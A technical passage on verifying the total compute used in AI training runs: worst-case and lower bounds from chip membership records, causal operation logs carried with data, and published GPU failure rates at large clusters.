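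The Delta study identified each GPU by its machine and its position there, so a replacement GPU would have the same label as the one it replaced. For several GPUs with serious memory errors, Cui and colleagues could say only that staff had "likely" replaced them. A membership record has to track each chip by the identity in its signed reports. Otherwise, it would merge the histories of the two chips and hide the gap in the old chip's reports.

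When many chips go silent together, the cause may be easier to confirm. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, including three from network problems and one after a tornado disturbed the power supply. An electricity company's record of a complete power cut would be good evidence that the chips had stopped, provided the site had no backup supply. But chips can keep computing when a network failure cuts off their outside connection or when the verifier's own systems fail. In the second case, the verifier knows why the reports are missing, but an operator who noticed the failure could have taken advantage of it.

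When a single chip stops reporting, a second device can help determine whether the chip has left or only lost its connection. In *SAFE^d* (2019), a scheme for networks of embedded devices, a device checks whether its neighbour has left before raising an alarm. In a training cluster, the operator also owns the neighbouring machines, so their reports are useful only if their own hardware signs them.

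Repairs cast doubt on a chip's identity as well as its activity. Physical tampering usually means taking a device offline, and Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer estimate that it takes hours to weeks, depending on the device's defences. Their scheme is secure only if the heartbeat period is at most half the time an attack takes. If extracting a chip's key took four hours, the chip would have to prove its presence at least every two hours. On Delta, draining, maintaining and rebooting a machine could take up to 48 hours. A chip that came back after that long without a seal would need a new inspection before the verifier trusted its reports.

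When a spare replaces a failed chip, the record must explain where each chip was while it wasn't reporting. The spare's timeline starts when the run began or when the operator received the chip, whichever was later. If the spare stayed in sealed packaging until it joined the run, the seal accounts for the time before its first report. The failed chip needs a custody record from the moment it stopped reporting, because a chip the operator calls dead might still work in another machine. If the operator scraps it without a witness, its time remains unaccounted for until the end of the run.

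## Computing the worst-case total

The membership record divides each chip's time into stretches with a trusted count of operations, stretches in which the chip is only known to have belonged to the run, and gaps. The verifier computes the worst-case total by assigning each stretch, including the gaps, the largest number of operations the chip could have performed for the run in that time, then adding up these numbers for all chips.

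| What the verifier knows about a stretch of a chip's time | Operations to add |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted counter readings at both ends | The difference between the readings |
| Valid reports place the chip in the run, but there is no trusted count | Peak rate × duration |
| No valid report | Peak rate × duration |
| Proof that the chip was off, sealed or fully occupied with other work | Zero |

No published paper seems to state the bound in this form, so the formula, proof and worked examples below are new. Treating chip-time as an upper limit is an older idea. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, points out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the compute of any single job, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the jobs were. Shavit also assumes that a training run uses every operation its chips can perform when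 he works out how many chips to inspect.

Other proposals use similar arithmetic to estimate compute. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute by multiplying peak rate, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. A provider that can't measure utilisation could assume a default value. That's reasonable for routine reporting, but not for a ceiling, because actual utilisation could be higher than the default.

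### The formula and its proof

The worst-case total, W, is:

W = K + Σ Hᵢ × (tᵢ − cᵢ − zᵢ)

K is the number of operations recorded by trusted counters. The rest of the formula adds the most operations each chip in the inventory could have performed in the time not accounted for. For chip i, Hᵢ is the peak rate and tᵢ is the number of seconds the operator had the chip during the run. The verifier subtracts two quantities from tᵢ: cᵢ, the seconds that a trusted counter covers, and zᵢ, the seconds for which there is proof that the chip did nothing for the run. The formula has no separate term for time when a chip is known to have been part of the run but its operations were not counted, because that time adds as much to the total as a gap in the attestations.

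The calculation takes five steps:

1. Fix the period, from the start of the run to the cutoff date, and choose a peak rate for each type of chip.
2. For every chip in the inventory, enter the peak rate multiplied by the time the operator had the chip during that period.
3. Wherever two trusted counter readings enclose a stretch, replace the figure for that stretch with the difference between the readings.
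4. Wherever there is proof that the chip did nothing for the run, enter zero.
5. Add up the figures for all the chips.

Suppose the run starts at midnight and a chip's nearest counter readings are at 23:30 and 00:30. The verifier should add all the operations counted between the readings, or the number the chip could perform in half an hour at its peak rate if that is smaller. The verifier must not divide the count in proportion to time, because the chip could have performed all of the operations after midnight. The same applies when a chip moves from another job to the run between two readings.

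W can't be too low, because each entry in the sum is at least as large as the work one chip did for the run during one stretch of time. If the entry comes from a trusted counter, it includes everything the chip did. If the verifier assumed peak speed, the chip can't have done more, because no chip runs faster than its peak. If the entry is zero, the chip did nothing for the run. Every operation in the run took place on a listed chip during one of these stretches, so W is at least the run's true total.

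The operator can't lower W by withholding valid reports. A missing report may turn counted time, or time entered as zero, into a gap. A gap adds at least as much to W as either, because a trusted count can't exceed what the chip could have done at peak.

The verifier can't lower W without more evidence. If all the counted work belonged to the run, and the chips spent all the remaining time working on it at peak, the true total would equal W and the records would be the same. Real chips don't sustain their published peak for long, so W is probably higher than any operator could reach, but the verifier can't tell from the records alone how much higher.

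### One day with four chips

Suppose four chips work on one run for a day. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Shavit uses for NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit format, and runs at 40% utilisation whenever it is working. In an hour of work, a chip could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak but performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸.

Chip A reports all day. Chip B also works all day, but three hours of its reports are missing. Chip C sends its last report at hour 10, crashes 20 minutes later and sits idle until an inspector seals it at hour 18. Chip D is a spare that joins the run at hour 11, and signed evidence shows that it was off until then.

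| Chip | Hours charged at peak, with membership reports only | Operations charged, with counters that survive gaps | Operations performed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ |
| B | 24 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | 18 | 4.32 × 10¹⁹ | 1.49 × 10¹⁹ |
| D | 13 | 1.87 × 10¹⁹ | 1.87 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 79 hours, or 2.84 × 10²⁰ operations | 1.31 × 10²⁰ | 1.03 × 10²⁰ |

With membership reports only, the worst-case total is almost 2.8 times the true total. Four chips can run for at most 96 chip-hours in a day, and only the proof that D was off for 11 hours and the seal on C for the last six hours reduce that number. Chip A therefore adds as much to the worst-case total as chip B, even though A never missed a report.

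Using the counters lowers the worst-case total to 1.31 × 10²⁰, which is 28% above the true total. B's next reading covers its three missing hours, so they add no excess. All of the excess comes from C, which worked for only 20 minutes of its eight unreported hours. C has no later reading, so the verifier has to count all eight hours at peak. If B's counter had restarted from zero during its gap, B's three hours would also count at peak and the total would be 1.38 × 10²⁰.

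The evidence that D was off lowers the worst-case total more than any other single item. Without it, the verifier would have to assume that D ran at peak for the first 11 hours, which adds 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations. The total would rise to 3.24 × 10²⁰ with membership reports only, or 1.71 × 10²⁰ with counters. D, a spare that was switched off all morning, would then add more to the total than C's entire gap. A lifetime counter would make this assumption unnecessary if D gave the same signed reading before the day began and when it joined.

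Applying a default utilisation of 40% to the 79 chip-hours would have given a better estimate here, 1.14 × 10²⁰, which is 11% above the true total. But if C had run at peak until hour 18 without reporting, instead of crashing, the reports would be identical and the true total would be 1.31 × 10²⁰. The estimate would then be too low, while the worst-case total with counters would equal the true total.

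### When a chip's time can count as zero

An entry of zero lowers the total more than any other, so it needs the strongest evidence. The simplest case is a data centre without electricity. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could confirm this from the building's power draw, if they also know about any on-site generators, or potentially with thermal imaging. They think this approach would be feasible within a year, but warn that cutting the power would cause harm if important non-AI computers shared the building. The approach also wouldn't help with a spare like D, because a meter for the whole building can't show that one chip was off.

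A chip proven to have been working on something else usually still can't be counted as zero in the worst-case total, because it may have had spare capacity for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues give this spare capacity, relative to the chip's peak performance in the format of its declared work, as (1 − h) × γ, where h is the share of that peak that the declared work uses and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the format available for hidden work. The spare capacity is zero only when h equals 1.

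For example, an A100 running verified 16-bit work at 40% utilisation has 60% of its capacity to spare. The chip can run 8-bit integer operations at twice its 16-bit peak, so if the rule counts integer operations, its spare capacity is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its 16-bit peak. The verifier would have to count 374 trillion unverified operations a second for this chip, even after confirming the 16-bit work.

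A trusted counter helps much more, because the verifier can subtract the operations that the other job needed from the number the chip performed. Scher and Thiergart warn that recomputation makes these two numbers differ, and that an operator could hide work in the difference. If the other job recomputed every activation, about a quarter of its executed operations would stay in the total unless the verifier could confirm they were repeats.

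### Four assumptions behind the bound

The proof assumes that the inventory is complete, that the reports are sound, that the peak rates are correct, and that nobody brought in work from elsewhere. If any of these assumptions is false, the true total could exceed W.

If a fifth, unlisted chip had worked on the run all day at 40% utilisation, the true total would have been 1.37 × 10²⁰, above the ceiling of 1.31 × 10²⁰. Rented chips are easy to leave off an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald expect that customers trying to avoid a compute limit could spread their work across several cloud providers, so the providers would probably have to share information. If a run were split this way, an inventory drawn from one provider's logs would cover only part of it.

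Avellar and Grunewald also describe a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The defendants allegedly tried to fool inspectors by setting out non-working replicas of servers that had already left the country, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

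Replicas might fool someone counting chips, but they wouldn't lower W by themselves. They can't sign reports, so the missing chips' time would remain a gap wherever those chips were. But if an inspector sealed a replica, the record would show zero for a chip that might be training a model in another country. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on its labels. That's harder for a broken chip like C, which may not be able to sign anything, so the inspector would have to identify it from its physical features before entering a zero.

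A false report matters only if it lowers the compute counted. Falsely claiming that a chip belonged to the run doesn't lower W, because membership adds as much to W as a gap does. But a false count or a false record of being switched off could make W too low. Attestation is weak against an operator with physical access, but Shavit argues that most physical attacks would damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. A worst-case total that relies on counters is therefore less certain until someone has inspected a sample of the chips.

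The peak rate has to be the highest that the chip could reach in any format the rule counts. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's 8-bit integer rate at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, almost twice the rate in the four-chip example. If C had switched to that format and run at peak for its eight unreported hours, the true total would have been 1.59 × 10²⁰ operations, well above the 16-bit ceiling. The verifier should also use the fastest clock speed that the hardware allows, because a chip's peak rate is its operations per clock cycle multiplied by its cycles per second. An operator that could run its chips 10% faster than specified would raise their peak by 10%.

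Even if all the rates and reports are right, W leaves out the compute used to produce any imported weights or synthetic data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tracking that compute with verifiable receipts. Secure processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, and the verifier could trace the receipts back to the random weights that training started from.

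Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could disguise the results of earlier computation as ordinary outside data. An operator might also describe several stages of one large run as unrelated runs. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the incoming data and record a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the data. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the system kept a running total.

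Petrie and Aarne's other option is to delay the reuse of data. If every run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and its results could not enter a new run for three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. This delay would slow cheating, but only an explanation of where the data came from, or a count of the work that produced it, can make W valid for the combined run.

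### Gaps on chips assigned to other jobs

The worst-case total has to include gaps on every chip in the inventory, even those the operator assigned to other jobs. A chip might report that it was serving a finished model at 9:00 and again at noon. If it sent no reports in between and no counter covers that time, it could have spent those three hours on the training run.

Suppose a site has 50,000 identical chips, of which 16,384 are training one model at 40% utilisation. Reports are missing for 1% of the site's chip-time. The verifier has counts it trusts for the remaining 99% and has confirmed that all the counted work on chips outside this run belonged to other jobs.

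The missing time is equivalent to 500 chips running at peak throughout. The run itself does as much work as 6,554 chips at peak, so counting the gaps at peak adds compute equal to 7.6% of the run's real total. The run's own chips really did some of this work during their gaps, so the worst-case total is 6.6% above the real one. If the verifier counted only the gaps on the run's own chips, the overestimate would be 1.5%, but the operator could then hide work on the other 33,616 chips.

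The bound is much looser if the verifier has only the operator's claims about what the other chips were doing. All the counted work on the site could then belong to the run, so the worst-case total is 3.1 times the run's actual compute.

The compute added for gaps depends on the size of the site rather than the size of the run, so it affects small runs most. For a run on 1,000 of these chips, the same missing time would add 125% of the compute the run actually used.

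The problem grows when the inventory includes other companies' chips. Shavit notes that several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and suggests treating them all as one operator with access to the world's entire stock. He uses a figure of 10 million chips for the future global stock. If each could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and 1% of their time were unreported, the gaps over 90 days would add 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 78 times the European threshold, to the worst-case total of every run in the world. A verifier would need good evidence that most of those chips couldn't have contributed before it could usefully bound a run of 10²⁵ operations.

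Shavit's system avoids this problem because it doesn't add up chip-time. Chips occasionally save traces of the models they are training, and inspectors look for traces of a large run on a random sample of chips. He estimates that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its completion. The 10 million chips must save the traces reliably, but they don't have to report on every hour.

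Because every run's worst-case total includes the same gaps, the verifier also can't add up the totals of several runs. Suppose the 50,000-chip site has three runs like the one above at the same time. Each has a worst-case total equivalent to 6,988 chips at peak, so the three add up to 20,964. But this sum counts the 500 chips' worth of missing time three times. The correct ceiling for the three runs together is their counted work plus the gaps once, or the equivalent of 19,964 chips at peak.

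This matters if all three runs are close to a legal limit. Suppose the limit is 400 chips' worth of work above the amount already counted for each run. All three worst-case totals would exceed the limit, but the missing time would be enough for only one run to have exceeded it. The verifier could conclude that at most one run was over the limit, but it couldn't clear any particular run.

### The matching lower bound

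The verifier can also use the same records to set a lower bound on the run's compute. It adds only the trusted counts that it can confirm belonged to the run, and counts everything else as zero.

With surviving counters, the lower bound for the four chips is 1.02 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% below the true total. It leaves out only the 20 minutes that C worked after its last report. The worst-case total is 1.31 × 10²⁰, so the true total lies within a range of 2.88 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is exactly what C could have done at peak during its eight unreported hours. With membership reports only, the lower bound is zero, because a chip can belong to a job and do nothing.

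Kimpson and colleagues also give a range, but theirs starts at the amount of work the operator declares. They assume this work happened, which a power meter can't confirm. If a verifier could confirm it another way, such as by re-running samples of the job, the declared work would provide a lower bound even without counters.

The lower bound depends on fewer assumptions than the worst-case total, because unlisted chips and imported work can only raise the true total and the calculation doesn't use the peak rate. However, the counts must not be too high, and the verifier needs better evidence about which job each chip was working on. Including another job's work by mistake is safe for the worst-case total, but in the lower bound it could make an innocent operator appear to have broken the rule.

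The lower bound should leave out recomputation, evaluations and work lost in crashes unless the law clearly counts them. If the four chips recomputed every activation and the law excluded that recomputation, the lower bound would fall to about 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

With trusted counters, the 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations calculated from the reported hours would be a lower bound for the run on 10,000 A100s. The European threshold lies between that figure and the 16-bit ceiling of 1.04 × 10²⁵. Without trusted counters or other evidence of the work done, the lower bound would be zero.

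## Counting only work that could have reached the model

In the four-chip example, the upper and lower bounds differed only because chip C might have worked at peak for eight unreported hours. But a chip can affect a model only if its results leave the chip. If C sent nothing in those eight hours and then lost power, anything it computed in that time was lost and can't have affected the weights.

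Petrie and Aarne sketch a method that counts only the operations that could have influenced a particular piece of data, such as a model's final weights. The worst-case total, by contrast, includes all the time in which chips could have worked on the run. With their method, the verifier needs to know where data went, but no longer needs a report for every hour of every chip's time.

### A log that travels with the data

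Each chip sits behind a security component that Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock, through which all its data and instructions must pass. The Interlock keeps a log of operation counts, with a separate entry for each source. The method has four steps:

1. The operator turns every chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The chip's Interlock creates a new session identity and sets that session's count to zero.
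3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. For sources already there, it keeps the higher count.

To find how many operations could have contributed to a piece of data, the verifier adds up the entries in the log attached to it:

C = Σ Lₛ

Here Lₛ is the highest count from session s that reached the data, directly or through other chips. Each count includes everything the chip did in that session before sending the message, even work unrelated to the message, so C is usually too high.

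The log needs separate entries because chips in a training job constantly pass results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running total, the second would report 3,000 and the first would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. After ten more messages, with no further work by either chip, the total would reach 610,000. Keeping the larger of the two totals would fix this case, but it would lose work whenever two chips had computed in parallel. With separate entries, the returning log lists 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, so only the 1,000 is new. (Vector clocks, which programmers use to work out which events in a network could have influenced which others, follow the same rule.)

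An entry takes 28 bytes, so a log of a million sources is about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically send one another. But the log grows with the number of sessions rather than the number of chips. For the 10,000 A100s in the running example, it would start at 280 KB and reach about 25 MB if the job crashed every day for 90 days and the operator power-cycled every chip each time. A log that size could burden smaller messages, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of counts if necessary.

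The log is sent before the data, so a chip could also keep computing during a long transmission and add newer, uncounted results to the end of it. To prevent this, the Interlock would add an allowance to the count in advance and halt the transmission if the chip exceeded that allowance. One second at the 8-bit peak for all 10,000 A100s comes to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the run. The allowance doesn't accumulate across messages, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts.

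### What happens to the gaps

C would have sent its last message just before it crashed, 20 minutes after its last report to the verifier, so the other chips would hold an almost complete count of its work. The total for the four chips would be about 1.03 × 10²⁰ operations, which matches the work they performed. The worst-case total is 1.31 × 10²⁰.

This result holds even if C didn't crash. Suppose it secretly worked at peak until hour 18. If it then sent its results to another chip, its log would go with them and the hidden work would appear in the total. If it lost power before sending them, the results would be gone. We also no longer need proof that chip D, the spare, was off all morning, because it has to power-cycle before it joins. An operator could save D's morning work to a disk and reload it later, but the saved file would have a log too.

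The same reasoning applies to gaps on chips assigned to other jobs, which made up most of the missing time that the verifier had to add to the run's total at the 50,000-chip site. With a causal log, these gaps add nothing unless data from those chips reaches the run.

Most of the improvement depends on a trustworthy count of each chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume the Interlock has one, and suggest obtaining it from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an approximation based on power use. If the verifier trusted none of these and counted each chip as running at peak speed until its last message, the four-chip total would be 2.57 × 10²⁰, only 10% below the 2.84 × 10²⁰ from membership reports alone.

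A causal log can also include too much. Suppose the operator scores the outputs of the model in training with a second model, which itself took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Once the second model returned its first score, the log would include all of that training. The total in the running example would rise from 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations, over the European threshold, although the European Commission doesn't require providers to count the training of such auxiliary models. Because the log lists sessions separately, the verifier could subtract the scoring model's training sessions if the operator showed what they were for.

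### Work that never leaves the chip

Petrie and Aarne concede one possible exception, work on messages that a chip never sends. Their example is failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning traces, the worked solutions that developers use to train models to reason.

Suppose 100 chips each generate one solution, check it, and send it only if it is correct. Ten succeed. The log then contains the work of ten chips, although the Commission would count all 100 attempts. Counting only those ten is correct in a narrow sense, because the same ten solutions would have gone into training if the other 90 chips had never been switched on. But the operator couldn't have known in advance which ten would succeed, so it had to run all 100.

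The undercount is small if chips stay on between attempts. A chip's count is cumulative within a session, so the count it sends with each success includes all earlier failures in that session. If a chip makes 1,000 attempts in one session and a tenth succeed, the log misses only the failures after the last success, about nine on average. To hide the failures, an operator could power-cycle the chip after every attempt, and the log would then miss all 900. Reloading the model each time would be slow, but splitting the attempts among many short sessions would have a similar effect.

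A verifier could close this loophole by requiring a final count from every session, whether or not it produced anything useful. If a final count went missing, the safe choice would again be to count that session at peak. So for generating data, at least, the verifier needs the membership record as well as the causal log.

### Restarts and checkpoints

A checkpoint has to be saved with its log, or the count restarts at zero when training resumes from it. Suppose the run in our example crashes on day 60, after 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the operator reloads the latest checkpoint without its log. The final model would appear to have taken only the 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations of the last 30 days.

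Petrie and Aarne propose that data leaving the chips include a signed certificate containing the detailed log. The certificate would also need a hash of the checkpoint, because otherwise an operator could attach an early, low count to later weights. Interlocks should treat any file without a valid certificate as outside data of unknown origin. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the companion report, suggests encrypting weights before they leave a device so that only approved devices can decrypt them. This would help because an operator who can't read the weights can't easily disguise them as something else.

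Certificates can let the verifier leave out work lost in a crash, which the membership method has to count. Without them, a worst-case total has to include both the lost work and the repeat, because the operator might have kept a copy of the weights from after the checkpoint. In a logged system, any such copy has its own certificate, so the lost hours will be counted if anyone uses it. If the operator power-cycles every chip after the crash, the new sessions start from the checkpoint's log and leave out the lost work. For the run that lost two hours every day, this would lower the total from 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is back under the European threshold.

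If the surviving chips stay on through the restart, however, their counters still include the lost hours, and the total stays at about 1.06 × 10²⁵. The same training run could therefore produce two different totals, depending only on how the operator restarts it. Both totals are safe, but the rules should specify which restart procedure to use.

Certificates also help when a run splits into branches. If the operator trains two versions from one checkpoint and later averages their weights, both versions' logs contain the entries from before the split. Merging the logs counts those entries once, whereas adding the two versions' compute totals would count them twice.

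### Weights and data from outside

An operator could still bring in results from an earlier run disguised as outside data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each Interlock record the hash and size of all incoming data, and that the operator show either that an auditor had inspected the data or that it was old.

For the first option, an auditor might read a random sample of the documents to check that people wrote them. If a model had written 1% of the documents, a sample of 300 would include at least one model-written document about 95% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and model-written text can be hard to tell from human writing.

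It is also difficult to say how much unexplained data could safely come in. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 GB. An allowance of 1 GB would keep out such a copy, but at roughly four bytes a token it would let in 250 million tokens of text written by another model, which is plenty for fine-tuning.

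The other option is to require that outside data reach a certain age before the run can use it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) listed cryptographically verified timestamps, which can show an input's age, among the things a security processor could check. In Petrie and Aarne's version, either an auditor confirms having seen the data's hash some time ago, or the hash appears in the history of a public blockchain. Changing even one bit of a file produces a new hash, so an operator who re-encodes old weights to disguise them has to start the waiting period again.

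The delay has to be long to stop an operator from chaining runs together. Petrie and Aarne assume ten restarts when they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months under a cap of 10²⁶ and a three-month delay. Nine are enough, because the first run doesn't have to wait, so the total is 27 months plus the time spent training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 10²⁷ operations in under ten months without the cap, but would take about three years with the cap and the delays. Since each stage takes about a month, the operator could rotate among four models during that time and lose hardly any computing time.

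The delay would also restrict honest operators, who couldn't train on last week's news or user conversations unless an auditor had inspected the data.

Much shorter delays could disrupt clusters that secretly train one model in parallel. Such clusters normally exchange data constantly, and Petrie and Aarne think that even a few seconds' delay might slow them meaningfully. The Interlocks could impose this delay by holding incoming data in a buffer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster sending out 200 million tokens a second would produce about 40 GB of traffic a second. A receiving cluster of the same size would need a 120 GB buffer, or 1.2 MB per chip, to hold that traffic for three seconds. Such a delay would barely slow clusters that train separately for hours between exchanges.

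No log would show that an operator had trained several models separately and joined them only when they were in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a mixture of experts, a system that sends each input to one or more specialised networks. If the experts never exchange data, each has its own log and each can stay under the cap. According to the report, smaller experts would probably make a weaker system. It suggests that regulators look for many similar training runs at the same time.

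### Comparison with the membership method

The membership method needs a complete inventory of chips, while the causal log needs control of every route by which data can enter. Under the causal log, the 120 unlisted chips that could push the running example over the threshold would not matter by themselves, because anything they sent would arrive as outside data. An unguarded cable would be a serious problem, because data could enter through it without being logged.

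The two methods also respond differently as chips come and go. The table assumes that both have trustworthy counters.

| Event | Charge under the membership method | Charge under the causal log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chip fails for good | Peak rate until the cutoff date or a seal | Nothing after its last message |
| A chip fails and rejoins | The rise in its counter, or peak rate if the counter was reset | Its last count to reach another chip, plus its work in the new session |
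| A spare joins | Peak rate for any earlier time without evidence | Only its work after the power-cycle |
| Reports to the verifier go missing | Peak rate, unless a later reading covers the time | Nothing, if the final model has its certificate |
| The final certificate goes missing | No change | No ceiling at all |

A causal log also bounds the compute of only the model it comes with. An operator could present a certificate for a small model and not mention a larger one. To show that no model on the site exceeded the limit, the operator would have to account for the rest of its chips as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes doing this through compute accounting, in which every workload gets a signed receipt and the security processors confirm which chips were idle. A chip that failed without issuing a receipt would leave a gap in this accounting too, unless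 the Interlocks blocked any run that went over the cap.

The hardware is more demanding than a counter because it has to encrypt and authenticate all traffic, so that nobody can strip off a log or send data without one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, its fast connection to nearby GPUs, would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Encrypting only the slower traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%. They therefore favour building the Interlock into the network card, which other manufacturers can replace. But chips joined by NVLink could then exchange data without sending it through the Interlock, so they would have to share one entry in the log. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much routing all of a chip's data through a security processor would reduce performance.

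In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator declares at the start which devices may communicate, and each device then sends its encryption key to the approved recipients. A replacement chip would need to be in that declaration, or the operator would have to repeat the key exchange. If an outside body has to approve every connection, an outage at that body could delay an honest operator's restart.

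The greatest weakness of a causal log is that one compromised chip could hide the compute of an entire run by receiving its weights and sending them to a fresh cluster, reporting a count of zero. In the membership method, a chip with a false counter can hide only its own work. Petrie and Aarne say that enclosures that only reveal tampering are sufficient for verification, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, but with a causal log an operator might need to tamper with only one. A verifier could reduce the risk by accepting weights only when several independently chosen chips had signed the same log, though an operator might compromise those as well.

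### How much of this exists

Nobody seems to have published a working causal log, even for a few chips. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype of their wider system, which takes high-resolution power measurements. They proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million and hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They think deployment could take two to four years if their components fit easily into existing machines. If chip designers have to build the components in, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

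*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that during that transition, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. A causal log would have to treat their output as outside data. If a run used both older and newer chips, the verifier would need the membership method for the older ones.

The safeguards for outside data may be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a cluster's traffic with optical splitters, reconfigurable network cards and timestamped hashes. The design is conceptual, but its parts are established or could be built from commercial hardware, and a single server or rack would be enough to demonstrate it.

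Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid custom chips. Before training, the operator would publish hashes of the starting weights, the data and the model's design. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network recorded traffic between servers. The verifier could then pick any step and demand a zero-knowledge proof, which would show, without revealing the model, that the declared procedure had produced the recorded results. This record follows training steps rather than chips, so replacing a chip wouldn't break it. However, the operator would have to keep enough checkpoints to replay the steps the verifier picked.

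They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips, and estimate that it would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. Like an Interlock in a network card, it can't monitor traffic between chips in the same server.

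## How much the bound overstates at measured failure rates

Until causal logs exist, a verifier has to rely on the membership record and its worst-case total. The overstatement ratio is that total divided by the operations the chips actually performed for the run, so a ratio of 1.5 means the total is 50% too high. The ratio depends on how often chips fail, how long they stay out of the run, and how much of the record the verifier discards when one report is missing. Several operators of large clusters have published data on failures.

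### How often large runs lose chips

The best-documented large run is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, which works out at one about every three hours. Meta blames confirmed or suspected hardware faults for about 78% of them. (The counts in the paper's own table suggest about 85%. It lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35% of 419.)

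Despite nearly nine interruptions a day, effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, stayed above 90%. Only three interruptions required significant work by staff, and software handled the rest. At that rate of interruption, a verifier would need a similarly automated way to enrol replacement chips.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a newer system of 504 NVIDIA B200s in South Korea, which had 17 failure events in 55 days. All these systems use eight-GPU servers, so their failures per server-day (one server running for one day) can be compared. The last two rates below are calculated from the published counts.

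| System | Chips | Failures per 1,000 server-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta research cluster RSC-1 | 16,000 A100s | 6.5 |
| Meta research cluster RSC-2 | 8,000 A100s | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 |
| South Korean cluster | 504 B200s | 4.9 |

The studies define failures differently, so the order of the rows may not mean much. But the rates are close enough to suggest that a server fails roughly one to two and a half times a year, whichever generation of chip it contains. Large jobs fail often mainly because they use so many servers. Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 0.23 hours (14 minutes) for one on 131,072. They measured a failure every 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the projection because, scaled in proportion to job size, it would mean a failure every half hour at 16,384 GPUs. Llama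 3's failure record fits the projection much better.

Failure rates also change over time. On RSC-1, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused one rise, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused another. Some increases came from new health checks, which probably revealed faults that were already there. A verifier who set an allowance for gaps during a month with few failures could easily find it too small later.

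At the largest scale, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports 44% effective training time when every chip must be working at once. Their alternative splits the job into replicas, each a group of chips that holds one copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its replica goes offline. This cuts the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three and raises effective training time to 80%.

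ByteDance's figures look better. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the company's ByteRobust system kept effective training time at 97% for three months on 9,600 GPUs. It also reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones (which slow or corrupt a job without raising an error) in the same period. Those counts probably cover many other jobs too, because a single job could hardly have failed every three minutes and lost only about five seconds each time, as the 97% figure would require. ByteDance's own paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), says that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job can take from several hours to days, and presents ByteRobust as a way to shorten that time.

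### The overstatement ratio

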